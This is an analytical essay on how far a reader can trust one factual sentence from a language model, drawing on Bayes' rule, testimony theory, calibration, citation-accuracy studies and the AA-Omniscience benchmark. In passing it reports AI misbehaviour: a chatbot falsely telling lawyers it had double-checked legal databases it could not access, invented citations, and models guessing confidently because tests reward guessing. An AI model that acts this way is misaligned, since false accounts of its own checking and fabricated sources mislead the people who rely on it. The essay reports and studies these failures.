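# Estimating how likely a single sentence from a language model is to be true when there is nothing else to check it against

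## What it means to give one generated sentence a probability

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and its most familiar form is a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Much of that text makes factual claims. Most readers can look up a claim if they care enough, but a reader who has only the sentence will find it harder to judge how far to rely on it.

A language model might write, "The engraver Joris Haverbeke was born in 1634." The engraver is invented, but the situation is ordinary. The sentence gives a precise year for an obscure person, and the reader has no reference work within reach. The philosopher P.D. Magnus asked more generally whether to believe a chatbot without independent confirmation, and he doubted that a reader can form any sensible expectation of the answer. Testing that doubt requires first knowing what the probability would be a probability of and where it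 could come from.

### From words to claims

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It adds one of these to the text and repeats the process. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, trace the GPT series back to training on this task of predicting what comes next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide training into two stages. Pretraining fits the model to the distribution of text in a very large collection. Post-training then adjusts the model, often to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model presents as fact.

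Birth dates are hard for a language model because they follow no pattern it could learn, and a person's name gives no hint of the date. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training does not reliably fix this, because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing has the better expected score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, though the correct date is in autumn.

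A probability applies to a claim that is either true or false, and one sentence often contains several such claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, count as a factual claim any statement that evidence can show to be true or false. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring long answers, defines a claim slightly more narrowly, as a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Opinions and advice don't count. O'Connor's lecture slides, *Factuality* (2025), reproduce a study in which Sewon Min and colleagues (2023) split biographies into such claims. A sentence calling Bridget Moynahan an American actress, model and producer became four claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. O'Connor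 notes that scores have risen considerably since 2023, but sentences still combine several claims.

If a sentence contains four claims and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all four are true is between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on how much the errors tend to occur together. If the errors are independent, it is 0.81. So a reader who wants a probability for the sentence should first decide which of its claims matters.

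Splitting has no natural stopping point, though. Metropolitansky and Larson divide the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags in two, then point out that one could keep going until reaching "California exists". Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In their example, John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the claim is cut to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds him opposing regulation of something else might think it false. The Haverbeke sentence looks like one clean claim, but it would still need clarifying if two engravers had that name.

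### What counts as independent evidence

Independent evidence is information about a claim from a source other than the model that generated the claim. An archive entry qualifies, but a statement from the model that it has checked the claim does not. Three cases are harder to classify.

Even a reader with nothing else to check the sentence against has some independent background knowledge, and it belongs in the calculation as a starting point. For example, somebody who has seen one of Haverbeke's prints, dated 1670, already has a rough idea of when he was born.

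A citation counts as independent evidence for a model's claim only after somebody reads the source, because the model generated the citation too. The source may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses cited by ten models were hallucinated. More often, the source exists but doesn't fully support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models that write cited reports. More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of them, but scores for factual accuracy against the cited sources ranged from 24% to 77%. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of three recent models on biomedical research questions, 37.4% of 4,649 citations to real sources fully supported the claim beside them and 46.7% partly supported it. A claim can still be true if its citation doesn't support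 it.

A second answer from the same model is the most tempting of the three. Disagreement is informative, since at most one of DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays could have been right, but agreement is much less so. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the answers from gpt-4.1 (a 2025 model) to a question were the same, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A different model's answer is independent evidence by the definition above, but its errors are only partly independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, about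 double what the baselines predicted or more.

### The estimate

Bayes' rule states how a reader should revise a probability when something new turns up. Here the new thing is that the model wrote the sentence. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that the model writes this sentence if it is true ÷ chance that it writes it if it is false)

Suppose the reader's background knowledge narrows Haverbeke's birth to 50 equally likely years. Before reading the sentence, the reader gives 1634 a probability of 1/50, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that the model answers this question with the right year 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the 49 wrong years. If 1634 is right, the chance that the model writes 1634 is 0.8. If another year is right, the model has to make an error (0.2) and pick 1634 from the 49 wrong years (1/49), so the chance is 0.2/49,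 or about 0.004. The first chance is 196 times the second. Multiplying the original odds of 1/49 by 196 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

The calculation therefore returns the same 0.8 that was put into it. The 49 in the starting odds cancels against the 49 wrong years over which the errors spread, so the result would be the same with 500 possible years. Laplace made this calculation two centuries ago in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability. He imagined a witness who reports which numbered ticket was drawn from an urn. If the witness can be mistaken but never lies, the probability that he named the right ticket is the probability that he is not mistaken, however many tickets there are.

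The result holds only if errors fall evenly across the wrong answers. Laplace warned that they will not if some tickets resemble the drawn one, or if the witness has a motive to name a particular ticket. Years can also resemble one another, as 1643 resembles 1634, and a model may be biased towards certain answers, as the 1 January among the wrong birthdays suggests. Suppose that whenever the true year is not 1650, half of the model's errors are 1650 because it is a round number. The model is still right 80% of the time for every true year, but its answer is true with a probability of only 0.14 when it writes "1650" and about 0.88 when it writes any other year.

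The probability also depends on the kind of claim. Suppose the sentence is "Haverbeke was also a spy", one engraver in 50 was a spy, and the model answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. There is only one wrong answer, so the model's errors are not spread over many alternatives as they are with a date. The starting odds of 1 to 49 rise by a factor of only four, to 4 to 49, a probability of about 0.075. A surprising claim with few alternatives therefore needs a far more accurate source than a date does. Laplace's version of the problem has an urn with one white ball among many black ones and a witness who announces that white was drawn.

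Laplace's treatment of two witnesses explains why repeated answers from a model can add little evidence. If two independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, both pick 1634 from 50 possible years, the probability that they are right rises to 0.999, because two separate mistakes would rarely land on the same year. Laplace added that agreement is much weaker evidence if witnesses who mean to deceive have been able to hear one another. In the extreme case, a model makes the same mistake every time, and its second answer leaves the probability at 0.8.

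When the claim is a date and errors are spread evenly, the probability that the sentence is true depends only on the model's reliability on that question, meaning the share of its claims there that are true. (Yang and colleagues use the word more broadly, for accurate, consistent and robust performance in general.) The reader does not know that share and cannot infer it from the sentence, because under the example's assumptions the model has a 1 in 50 chance of writing "1634" whether its reliability is 0.95 or 0.4. A reader who finds those two values equally plausible can average them to get 0.675. Any better estimate has to come from how the model does on similar questions, and somebody has to choose that group of similar cases, called the reference class.

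### Judging the numbers

One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If the reader gives the sentence a probability of 0.8 and it turns out to be false because Haverbeke was born in 1641, that should happen one time in five. The reader can test probabilities only in groups, and a group can succeed or fail in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims given 80% are true. Discrimination is how well the scores rank true claims above false ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. For example, three people might score the same ten claims, of which eight are true and two are false. Anna gives every claim 0.8. Ben gives each true claim 0.4 and each false one 0.3. Clara gives 1.0 to six true claims and 0.5 to the other four, two of which are true.

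| Scorer | Calibrated? | True–false pairs ranked correctly (ties count half) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 50% | 0.16 |
| Ben | No | 100% | 0.31 |
| Clara | Yes | 87.5% | 0.10 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her probabilities don't help identify the two false claims. Ben's probabilities completely separate the true claims from the false ones, but anyone who took them at face value would disbelieve eight true claims. The Brier score in the last column penalizes both faults. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and assigning 0.5 to every claim scores 0.25.

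Ding treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right and computed Brier scores on GPQA for six combinations of model and prompt. The scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, all worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Ding does not present agreement as a calibrated probability, but measures what happens when a system treats it as one. For gpt-4.1, agreement also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because so many answers were near full agreement.

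### Three meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says a reader cannot assign a probability to the Haverbeke sentence may mean that no number is warranted, that only a wide range is warranted, or that a number exists but gives little information about this sentence. Each of these claims needs a different reply.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, comes closest to denying that any number is warranted. He writes that even with every detail of the system in hand, he could not form "a sensible expectation" of how likely its output is to be true. He adds that a single error rate would make no sense, because chatbots differ from one another, developers alter the models between sessions, and results vary with the topic and the wording of the prompt. These are good reasons not to give one percentage for all chatbot text, but they seem only to complicate, not rule out, a figure for one dated version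 of one model on one narrow kind of question. Magnus himself allows in a footnote that a cautious Bayesian ends up with some degree of belief. Refusing to give any number is also hard to sustain in the example, because a reader with no view of the model's reliability could have no view even on whether it does better than picking one of the 50 years at random, which is right 2% of the time.

A more modest claim is that only a range is warranted. A reader might have grounds for thinking that the model's reliability on obscure birth years lies between 0.3 and 0.95, but no grounds for choosing any value within that range. Because the calculation uses this reliability as the probability that the claim is true, that probability also lies between 0.3 and 0.95. The reader could average over the range to get a single figure, but would have to invent the weights. Whether the range is too wide depends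 on how the answer will be used. It may be acceptable for answering a pub quiz question but not for engraving a birth year on a gravestone. Better data on similar questions could narrow the range.

Anna's 0.8 is well founded, and a thousand more claims might confirm it to the second decimal. The remaining complaint is that she would give the same 0.8 to a true year and a false one, and better data of that sort would not change this. To distinguish them, a reader needs some signal that differs between the two.

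## What readers rely on when they weigh expert and reference text

If the sentence about Haverbeke's birth appeared in a printed dictionary of engravers, most readers would accept it, even though they would have no better way to check it. They would assume that the writer found the year in a parish register or an older dictionary, had no motive to invent one, and would have written "about 1634" if the records were unclear. They might also assume that an editor read the entry. Readers can't confirm any of this from the sentence itself, but each assumption, if true, makes a false year less likely to be printed.

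Philosophers call what people tell one another testimony, and they usually trace its value to the speaker's competence and sincerity, meaning that the speaker is in a position to know and says what he or she believes. Magnus gives the example of a student who mentions coming from Vermont. Magnus believes it without questioning it, because he takes for granted that the student knows and is being honest. By Bayes' rule, the remark raises the odds that the student is from Vermont, because such a student is far more likely to say "Vermont" if it is true than if it is false.

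Readers can seldom judge either quality directly in a stranger's work, so they rely on signs that tend to accompany them. A historian has a reputation to lose, colleagues may correct a wrong date in print, and publishers employ editors. Careful writers also admit when they don't know or are guessing, which helps readers tell the shakier claims from the firmer ones in a way that a good average record can't. Anna had no such signal when she gave all ten claims the same 0.8.

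### Whether a hearer needs a reason to believe

Epistemologists disagree over when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them until something counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces reductionism to David Hume and non-reductionism to Thomas Reid.

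Some reductionists want evidence that people generally tell the truth. Such evidence is hard to get without circularity, because a hearer who checks Alice's word against Bill's then has to check Bill's. This requirement also treats all testimony alike, although friends may be excellent sources on their own taste in music and poor ones on politics. Other reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Critics object that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has hardly any such reasons but still seems entitled to believe the answer.

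Critics usually complain that non-reductionists license gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be written in English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no specific reason to doubt this, but believing it would be foolish because nothing connects the marks with the truth.

A language model's sentence is more like the notebook than the stranger's directions, though people have more experience with chatbots than with aliens. Reid's defence of trust also appeals to a human disposition to tell the truth, and that argument doesn't by itself extend to a model. Someone who agrees with Reid about people could therefore still require positive reasons to trust a machine. Those reasons would have to be about this model on this sort of question, because "chatbots are mostly right" doesn't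 distinguish between topics any more than "people are mostly right" does. Most readers would get them from a published test, which is also testimony, so a strict reductionist would ask why the reader trusts the testers.

Philosophers also dispute whether generated text counts as testimony at all. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks it fits neither theories of instruments nor theories of testimony. Theories of instruments explain when a driver may trust a fuel gauge but barely cover sentences, and theories of testimony assume a human speaker. He proposes a separate category, technology-based beliefs. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that nobody has worked out when such a belief would be justified, and looks instead at whether the recipient takes the output at face value.

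For a reader who wants a probability, the label likely matters less than either side suggests. People reasonably trust a thermometer that has worked before, even though it has neither competence nor sincerity in the human sense. They need some reason to think it is reliable in the conditions where they use it.

Iizuka also shows how a reader could do better than the source. Let *a* be the chance that the model's claim is true, and *b* the chance that the reader judges a claim correctly, accepting it if true and ignoring it if false. Then the chance that an accepted claim is true is:

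ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a model is right 60% of the time and a reader judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the reader accepts are true. That figure drops to 69% if the reader judges correctly only 60% of the time, and to 60% if the reader tosses a coin. Iizuka doesn't claim that anyone can judge with 90% accuracy. He thinks it is unknown whether false statements from an AI contain detectable signs of falsehood, as human ones may, and some psychological evidence suggests that people are bad at spotting falsehoods even from human speakers.

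### Magnus's five tests

Magnus examines what such a filter might consist of. He takes five methods people use to assess claims they find online, from a list he first made when writing about Wikipedia in 2009, and asks whether each still works on a chatbot's claims.

People give weight to a claim because it comes from an established source and discount one from a disreputable source. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority of this sort. He uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In Magnus's account, a chatbot has a model only of which words follow which, and no model of the world they describe. Telling it to answer truthfully adds to the prompt and so changes which words are likely to come next.

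He illustrates this with a language model that learns chess from game records mixed with chatter among players. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He also gives a real example, in which a judge fined two American lawyers in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked legal databases, which it couldn't access.

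Style is a weaker clue than authority, but it often helps with human writers. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually spent time around physics and learned some of it. Suppose half the people writing about a topic know it, and nine in ten of them sound like experts, compared with one in ten of the rest. An expert tone then raises the odds that a writer knows the topic from even to 9 to 1. A model trained to imitate existing text can sound expert on any subject, whether or not its claims are true. If it sounds equally expert either way, its tone doesn't change the odds that a claim is true.

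Readers can use a claim's plausibility to accept it or to reject it. They can reject an absurd claim whoever makes it, and Magnus accepts that this still works for language models. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a term from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers, several of them his own. One answer said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is wrong, because the last two names don't match the thesis's name.

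Magnus thinks it is sometimes reasonable to accept a claim because it sounds plausible, if a person sincerely asserts it and not much is at stake. But in his view, a chatbot does not distinguish asserting from guessing. Plausibility alone would be weak evidence for the birth year in the Haverbeke sentence. If a print of his is dated 1670, then 1634 is a plausible year of birth, but so are 1631 and 1641.

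A reader can also test a source on subjects they already know. Magnus calls this calibration, a different sense of the word from matching stated probabilities to outcomes. If a guidebook is right about the reader's home town, it is probably right about the next town too, because it would be a coincidence if the book were reliable only about the places the reader happened to know.

Magnus's counterexample is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When he asked ChatGPT about it at the start of a session, the reply was that it had no information. In other sessions he began with inductive risk, a much-discussed argument about values in science that is related to the thesis, and the answer could be pretty good. When he then asked how inductive risk related to the thesis, he got several paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk and wanted to learn about the thesis would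 have gained confidence in ChatGPT just before its answers got worse. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, and Magnus reports that the example worked throughout 2023, so it can't show how a current model would answer.

The weakness it points to may last longer than the example. Readers tend to know most about subjects that many people have written about, and models have had the most text to learn from on those same subjects. Both know less about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays that appear only once in the training text gives a reason to expect this of models. It would then be no coincidence if a chatbot did well on what its reader could check and badly on the rest. A fairer test would use facts that the reader happens to know but few people have written about, such as the history of a small village.

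Finally, a reader can compare sources and believe only what several of them agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the reader little better off than asking once. Ding's results support him about asking one chatbot repeatedly, since gpt-4.1 was often wrong even when most of its answers agreed. He seems too pessimistic about comparing different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two models that are both wrong often make the same mistake. When they make different mistakes, though, a reader who compares their answers will see the disagreement. Magnus also objects that someone willing to consult traditional sources as well has little need of the chatbot.

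He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can't be trusted. There may be other methods, and readers can combine these five. He advises readers to trust a chatbot only for a reason they can explain clearly, which is close to what the reductionists ask of every hearer.

### Reputation and the chance to ask questions

None of the five tests directly concerns what happens to a source after it gets something wrong. This is central to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a LessWrong essay by the user TsviBT, who argues that people stake some reputation on what they assert. Others keep track of who has been right about which subjects and discount those who have been wrong. They can also question the speaker, ask what the speaker is least sure of, and trace a claim to its origin. For example, if Bob and Carol both speak ill of Alice but each got the story from Eve, a careful listener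 counts them as one witness.

On this view, a generated sentence has no author who could lose standing or explain what they meant. TsviBT adds that people asked about even a mildly specialized subject will generally say they don't know, while language models give that answer much less often. TsviBT bases this on personal experience, mostly with questions about reproductive biology.

Several forum commenters on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* reject its emphasis on minds and speakers. One writes that what counts for most kinds of text is "how well the text matches the world", and that who or what produced it matters much less. Another says the essay should just have told people not to cite dubious sources without checking them, and considers most recent models more reliable than most people. That commenter gives no measurements, and "most people" is an odd standard for a reader who would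 otherwise open an encyclopedia.

A third commenter helps clarify the disagreement with two imagined posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in arithmetic. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans. If both posts turned out to be generated by a language model, the number would be worth as much as before, but the accounts would be worth nothing.

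The commenters are right that the reader is estimating how likely the sentence is to match the world, but reputation was always evidence about that match. Readers don't need it for the Collatz number, which they can test directly, but a reader with no reference work can't check Haverbeke's birth year and needs a substitute for reputation. A model's measured record could be that substitute, as a thermometer's is, if somebody has kept it for questions of this kind.

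Being able to question the source makes less difference than the essay implies. A chatbot will answer follow-up questions, but the lawyers' experience shows that those answers may be unreliable. Encyclopedia readers usually can't question the author at all. They are protected by the thousands of other people who have read the same entry, some of whom knew the subject and complained about mistakes, whereas a sentence generated for one person has often had no other reader.

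### How often human text is wrong

All of this assumes that the safeguards on human text work reasonably well. People once doubted Wikipedia's safeguards because it had no named authors and let almost anyone edit. Magnus remarks that readers partly got over those worries, though Wikipedia also adopted policies that made misinformation harder to add.

The best-known test of Wikipedia is a 2005 investigation by the journal Nature, which Jim Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. Nature's staff paired Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica entries on the same scientific subjects and sent each of 50 pairs to an expert, without saying which entry was which. They received usable reviews for 42 pairs. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. They also found four serious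 errors in each encyclopedia, such as misreading an important concept. The worst pair was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica, including small ones such as calling him the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th.

Encyclopædia Britannica attacked Nature's entire review in *Fatally Flawed* (2006). A blog post by Rob (2006), *Encyclopaedia Britannica rebuts Nature*, quotes Britannica's central charges that dozens of the supposed inaccuracies were not inaccuracies and that some of the articles Nature examined were not in the encyclopedia. According to The Scientist's *Heavyweight bout*, Nature had already conceded that its reviewers could have made occasional errors. Nature later published a response to Britannica's objections.

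If the reviewers raised false alarms about Britannica, they probably raised some about Wikipedia too, since they didn't know which text they were reading. False alarms would therefore distort the total error counts more than the comparison between the two. Reviewing the wrong articles would be worse, because then the reviewers wouldn't be comparing Wikipedia with Britannica.

Even if every count is right, Nature's result doesn't show how likely a single sentence is to be true. It counts errors per entry, not per claim, and includes omissions, which are not false claims. If an average entry made 100 claims and every error counted were a false claim, about 97% of Britannica's claims and 96% of Wikipedia's would be true. With 30 claims per entry, the figures would be 90% and 87%. The comparison is also more than twenty years old and covered only science.

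Journal articles allow a more exact count of a slightly different kind of error, because researchers can check whether a cited source supports the statement attributed to it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that checked 32,074 such statements, which it calls quotations. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

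About half of these errors were major, making up 8.0% of all quotations. In one, an article stated that immediate memory stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. Minor errors made up 7.8%. For instance, one article reported "42 patients", but its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes cases where an author cited a review for somebody else's finding, which is poor scholarship but can leave the reader with a true statement.

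The 16.9% is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Some studies counted references and others counted each use of a reference, so Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the 46 studies. The average error rate was 12.7% in those 22 and 21.5% in the rest. Their earlier meta-analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported 25.4% from 28 studies, but the newer way of counting gave 17.0% for the same studies. Results also vary so much between studies that the error rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

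Error rates have not improved since researchers began measuring them in the 1980s, despite decades of advice to authors and editors. A journal's impact factor, which measures how often other articles cite it, was only weakly linked to accuracy, so readers can't rely much on a journal's prestige. Times Higher Education reported that a separate study of 250 citations in five leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, found that 25% did not support the statement they accompanied.

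*OpenBioRQ* tested three recent models on biomedical questions and found that about 16% of their citations to real sources did not support the claim even partly. That is about twice the 8.0% rate of major errors in medical journals, but the comparison is rough because the judges, questions and definitions all differed.

Human authors and language models differ more clearly in how often they invent sources. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that a *Lancet* study checked 97.1 million references in published biomedical papers and judged 4,046 of them likely fake, or about one in 24,000. In the earlier test of ten models, even the lowest rate of hallucinated web addresses was about one in 33. Published papers have been edited, unlike raw model output, but editing alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Human authors often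 misreport what they have read or cite what they haven't, but they rarely make up a source.

That difference may be shrinking. The rate of fake references rose twelvefold between 2023 and 2025, and the timing suggests that some authors paste in generated ones. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI. A reader who trusts a journal article because a person wrote it can be less sure than a few years ago that a person did.

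These figures show that a reader who accepts a sentence from a good journal is relying on safeguards that fail fairly often. They don't measure the share of claims in human text that are false, because an unsupported statement may still be true and a correctly cited one may repeat a mistake in its source.

### Which of Magnus's premises hold up

Much of Magnus's argument depends on the premises that a chatbot has no model of the world and that it does not distinguish between conjecture and assertion.

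Magnus himself discusses the main evidence against the first. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model only on records of the board game Othello. It learned to suggest legal moves, and they found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus accepts the result but doubts that it applies to chatbots, which also learn from debates about the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play. In a chatbot, any model of the board would be part of a larger model of discourse, and other associations could overwhelm it.

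This reply is a large concession, because if learning to predict text can produce an internal picture of an Othello board, a chatbot could in principle represent other parts of the world too. The remaining claim, that context will sometimes mislead the chatbot, is very likely true, but how often this happens has to be measured, and the rate may differ between statements about a capital city and statements about an obscure engraver.

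The lawyers' case is also dated, because their chatbot couldn't consult a database and many systems now search for documents and cite them. So "all it has are words" no longer describes every chatbot. But access to sources has not made chatbots' claims dependable, as the uneven accuracy scores in *Cited but Not Verified* show.

Even if the first premise were correct, a reader could still assign a probability to a sentence. The odds that it is true depend on how much more often the language model writes such a sentence when it is true than when it is false. If the language model had a model of the world, that would help explain a good ratio, but a reader can use the ratio without the explanation, just as people used willow bark for pain long before anyone understood how it worked.

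Magnus's own example counts against the second premise. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis at the start of a session, it replied that it had no information. It abstained, which is what he values in a careful human writer. This behaviour was fragile, since it disappeared once he had asked about inductive risk. But if the system had no way to separate what it can answer from what it can't, it could only have declined by luck.

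DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays fit Magnus's description well. But if models guess because most tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, a different scoring rule could change that behaviour. The premise would then describe a result of how some models were trained, which need not apply to every chatbot.

A model's tendency to abstain helps a reader judge a single sentence only if the reader knows how often it abstains. Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and would get the other 40 wrong. If it always answers, 60% of its answers are true. If it declines 30 of the 40 and mistakenly declines 5 of the 60, it gives 65 answers, of which 55 are true, or about 85%. The sentence "Haverbeke was born in 1634" looks the same in both cases. Readers of a dictionary of engravers have some idea of what its authors do when records are missing, so they can learn something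 from an unqualified "1634". Readers of a chatbot's answer would need to know how often that model leaves such questions unanswered, and how often it is wrong when it answers.

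## Why an average error rate does not settle a single sentence

A reader could assign a probability to the sentence about Haverbeke if they knew how often the model is wrong on similar questions, but the sentence is similar to several kinds of question. The model may have different error rates for claims about art history, obscure people and exact years, and the sentence belongs to all three groups. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem.

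An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the rates can be. Suppose somebody has checked 1,000 of the model's claims about artists:

| Kind of claim | Checked | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known artist, exact date | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Well-known artist, other fact | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Obscure artist, exact date | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Obscure artist, other fact | 200 | 150 | 75% |

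Of the 1,000 claims, 86% are true. The figure is 75% for exact dates and 62% for claims about obscure artists. All three figures are correct, and all three groups include the claim about Haverbeke's birth year. But the claims most like it are exact dates for obscure artists, and only 35% of those are true.

The broader figures give little indication of this. Someone who knew all three and the number of claims of each kind could work out only that the share for obscure dates lies between 25% and 55%, and would have to check obscure dates to narrow that range.

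The usual advice is to use the narrowest group for which good data exist, but narrower groups contain less data. With 100 obscure dates, the 35% error rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. If only ten of those dates concern engravers, the uncertainty for engravers is roughly 30 points. The narrowest group contains only the Haverbeke sentence. Its error rate is either zero or 100%, and the reader can't tell which without already knowing whether the sentence is true.

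A narrower group is also no better if the feature that defines it is unrelated to errors. Sorting claims by the day of the week, for example, would only waste data. Obscurity is a sensible feature, because Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays gives reason to expect more errors about obscure people. Min and colleagues' 2023 study of generated biographies did find more errors about rarer people, and more errors later in a text. The models it tested are long out of date, so its error rates no longer apply. A reader who has only one sentence also can't use its position, because they can't tell whether it opened the model's answer or came 30 lines down.

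### Magnus's case against a single figure

Magnus objects to a single error rate because of this kind of variety. He adds that even an apparent improvement in a chatbot can be hard to interpret. When a chatbot stops giving a terrible answer that people have publicly mocked, its developers may have made it better in general or may have fixed only that answer. Magnus therefore asks what a reader can do without measurement.

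Models differ, and figures for their accuracy go out of date. On one test of factual recall, the best accuracy of any model was 39% in November 2025, 57% in April 2026 and 67% in September 2026. A reader relying on a figure for "chatbots" from the year before would be badly misinformed.

If testers keep most of their questions secret, developers can't fix the answers to those questions one at a time, so a higher score is better evidence of general improvement.

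The effect of earlier conversation is harder to deal with. ChatGPT 3.5 answered Magnus differently about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis after he had asked about inductive risk. A test that puts every question in a new session would miss this. Testers could repeat each question after different opening questions, but there are too many possible conversations to cover them all.

Results can vary even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same data-analysis task 20 times. Three of the 20 programs it wrote did not run. Eight did about as well as middling entries from human statisticians in a 2016 competition. Two produced average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The results don't give an error rate for factual sentences, because this was a programming task,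 but an average over the 17 working programs would not describe any of them.

Perrett and colleagues also object to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, because such tests ignore the size of a mistake. If Haverbeke was born in 1635, the answers "1634" and "1834" each count as one error. A reader who wants to know which century he worked in could use the first answer but would be misled by the second.

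### What AA-Omniscience measures

The accuracy figures above come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources and helped filter out ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer such as a name, a date or a number.

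Models have to answer from memory, without searching, and are instructed that "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model:

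- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partly correct ones and refusals to answer.
- The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

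When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores have since risen a lot. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this version has 3,000 questions and omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

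Different models also lead in different subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test, names Claude 4.1 Opus as the leader in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in the sciences. General ability was also a poor guide to performance on the test. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong scores on reasoning and coding tests had high hallucination rates, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that did worse on those tests, was among the better models on the AA-Omniscience index.

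These rankings help someone choose a model for legal questions, but they don't give an error rate for legal claims. That is because the published chart for each field ranks models from best to worst and doesn't show whether law is harder than health.

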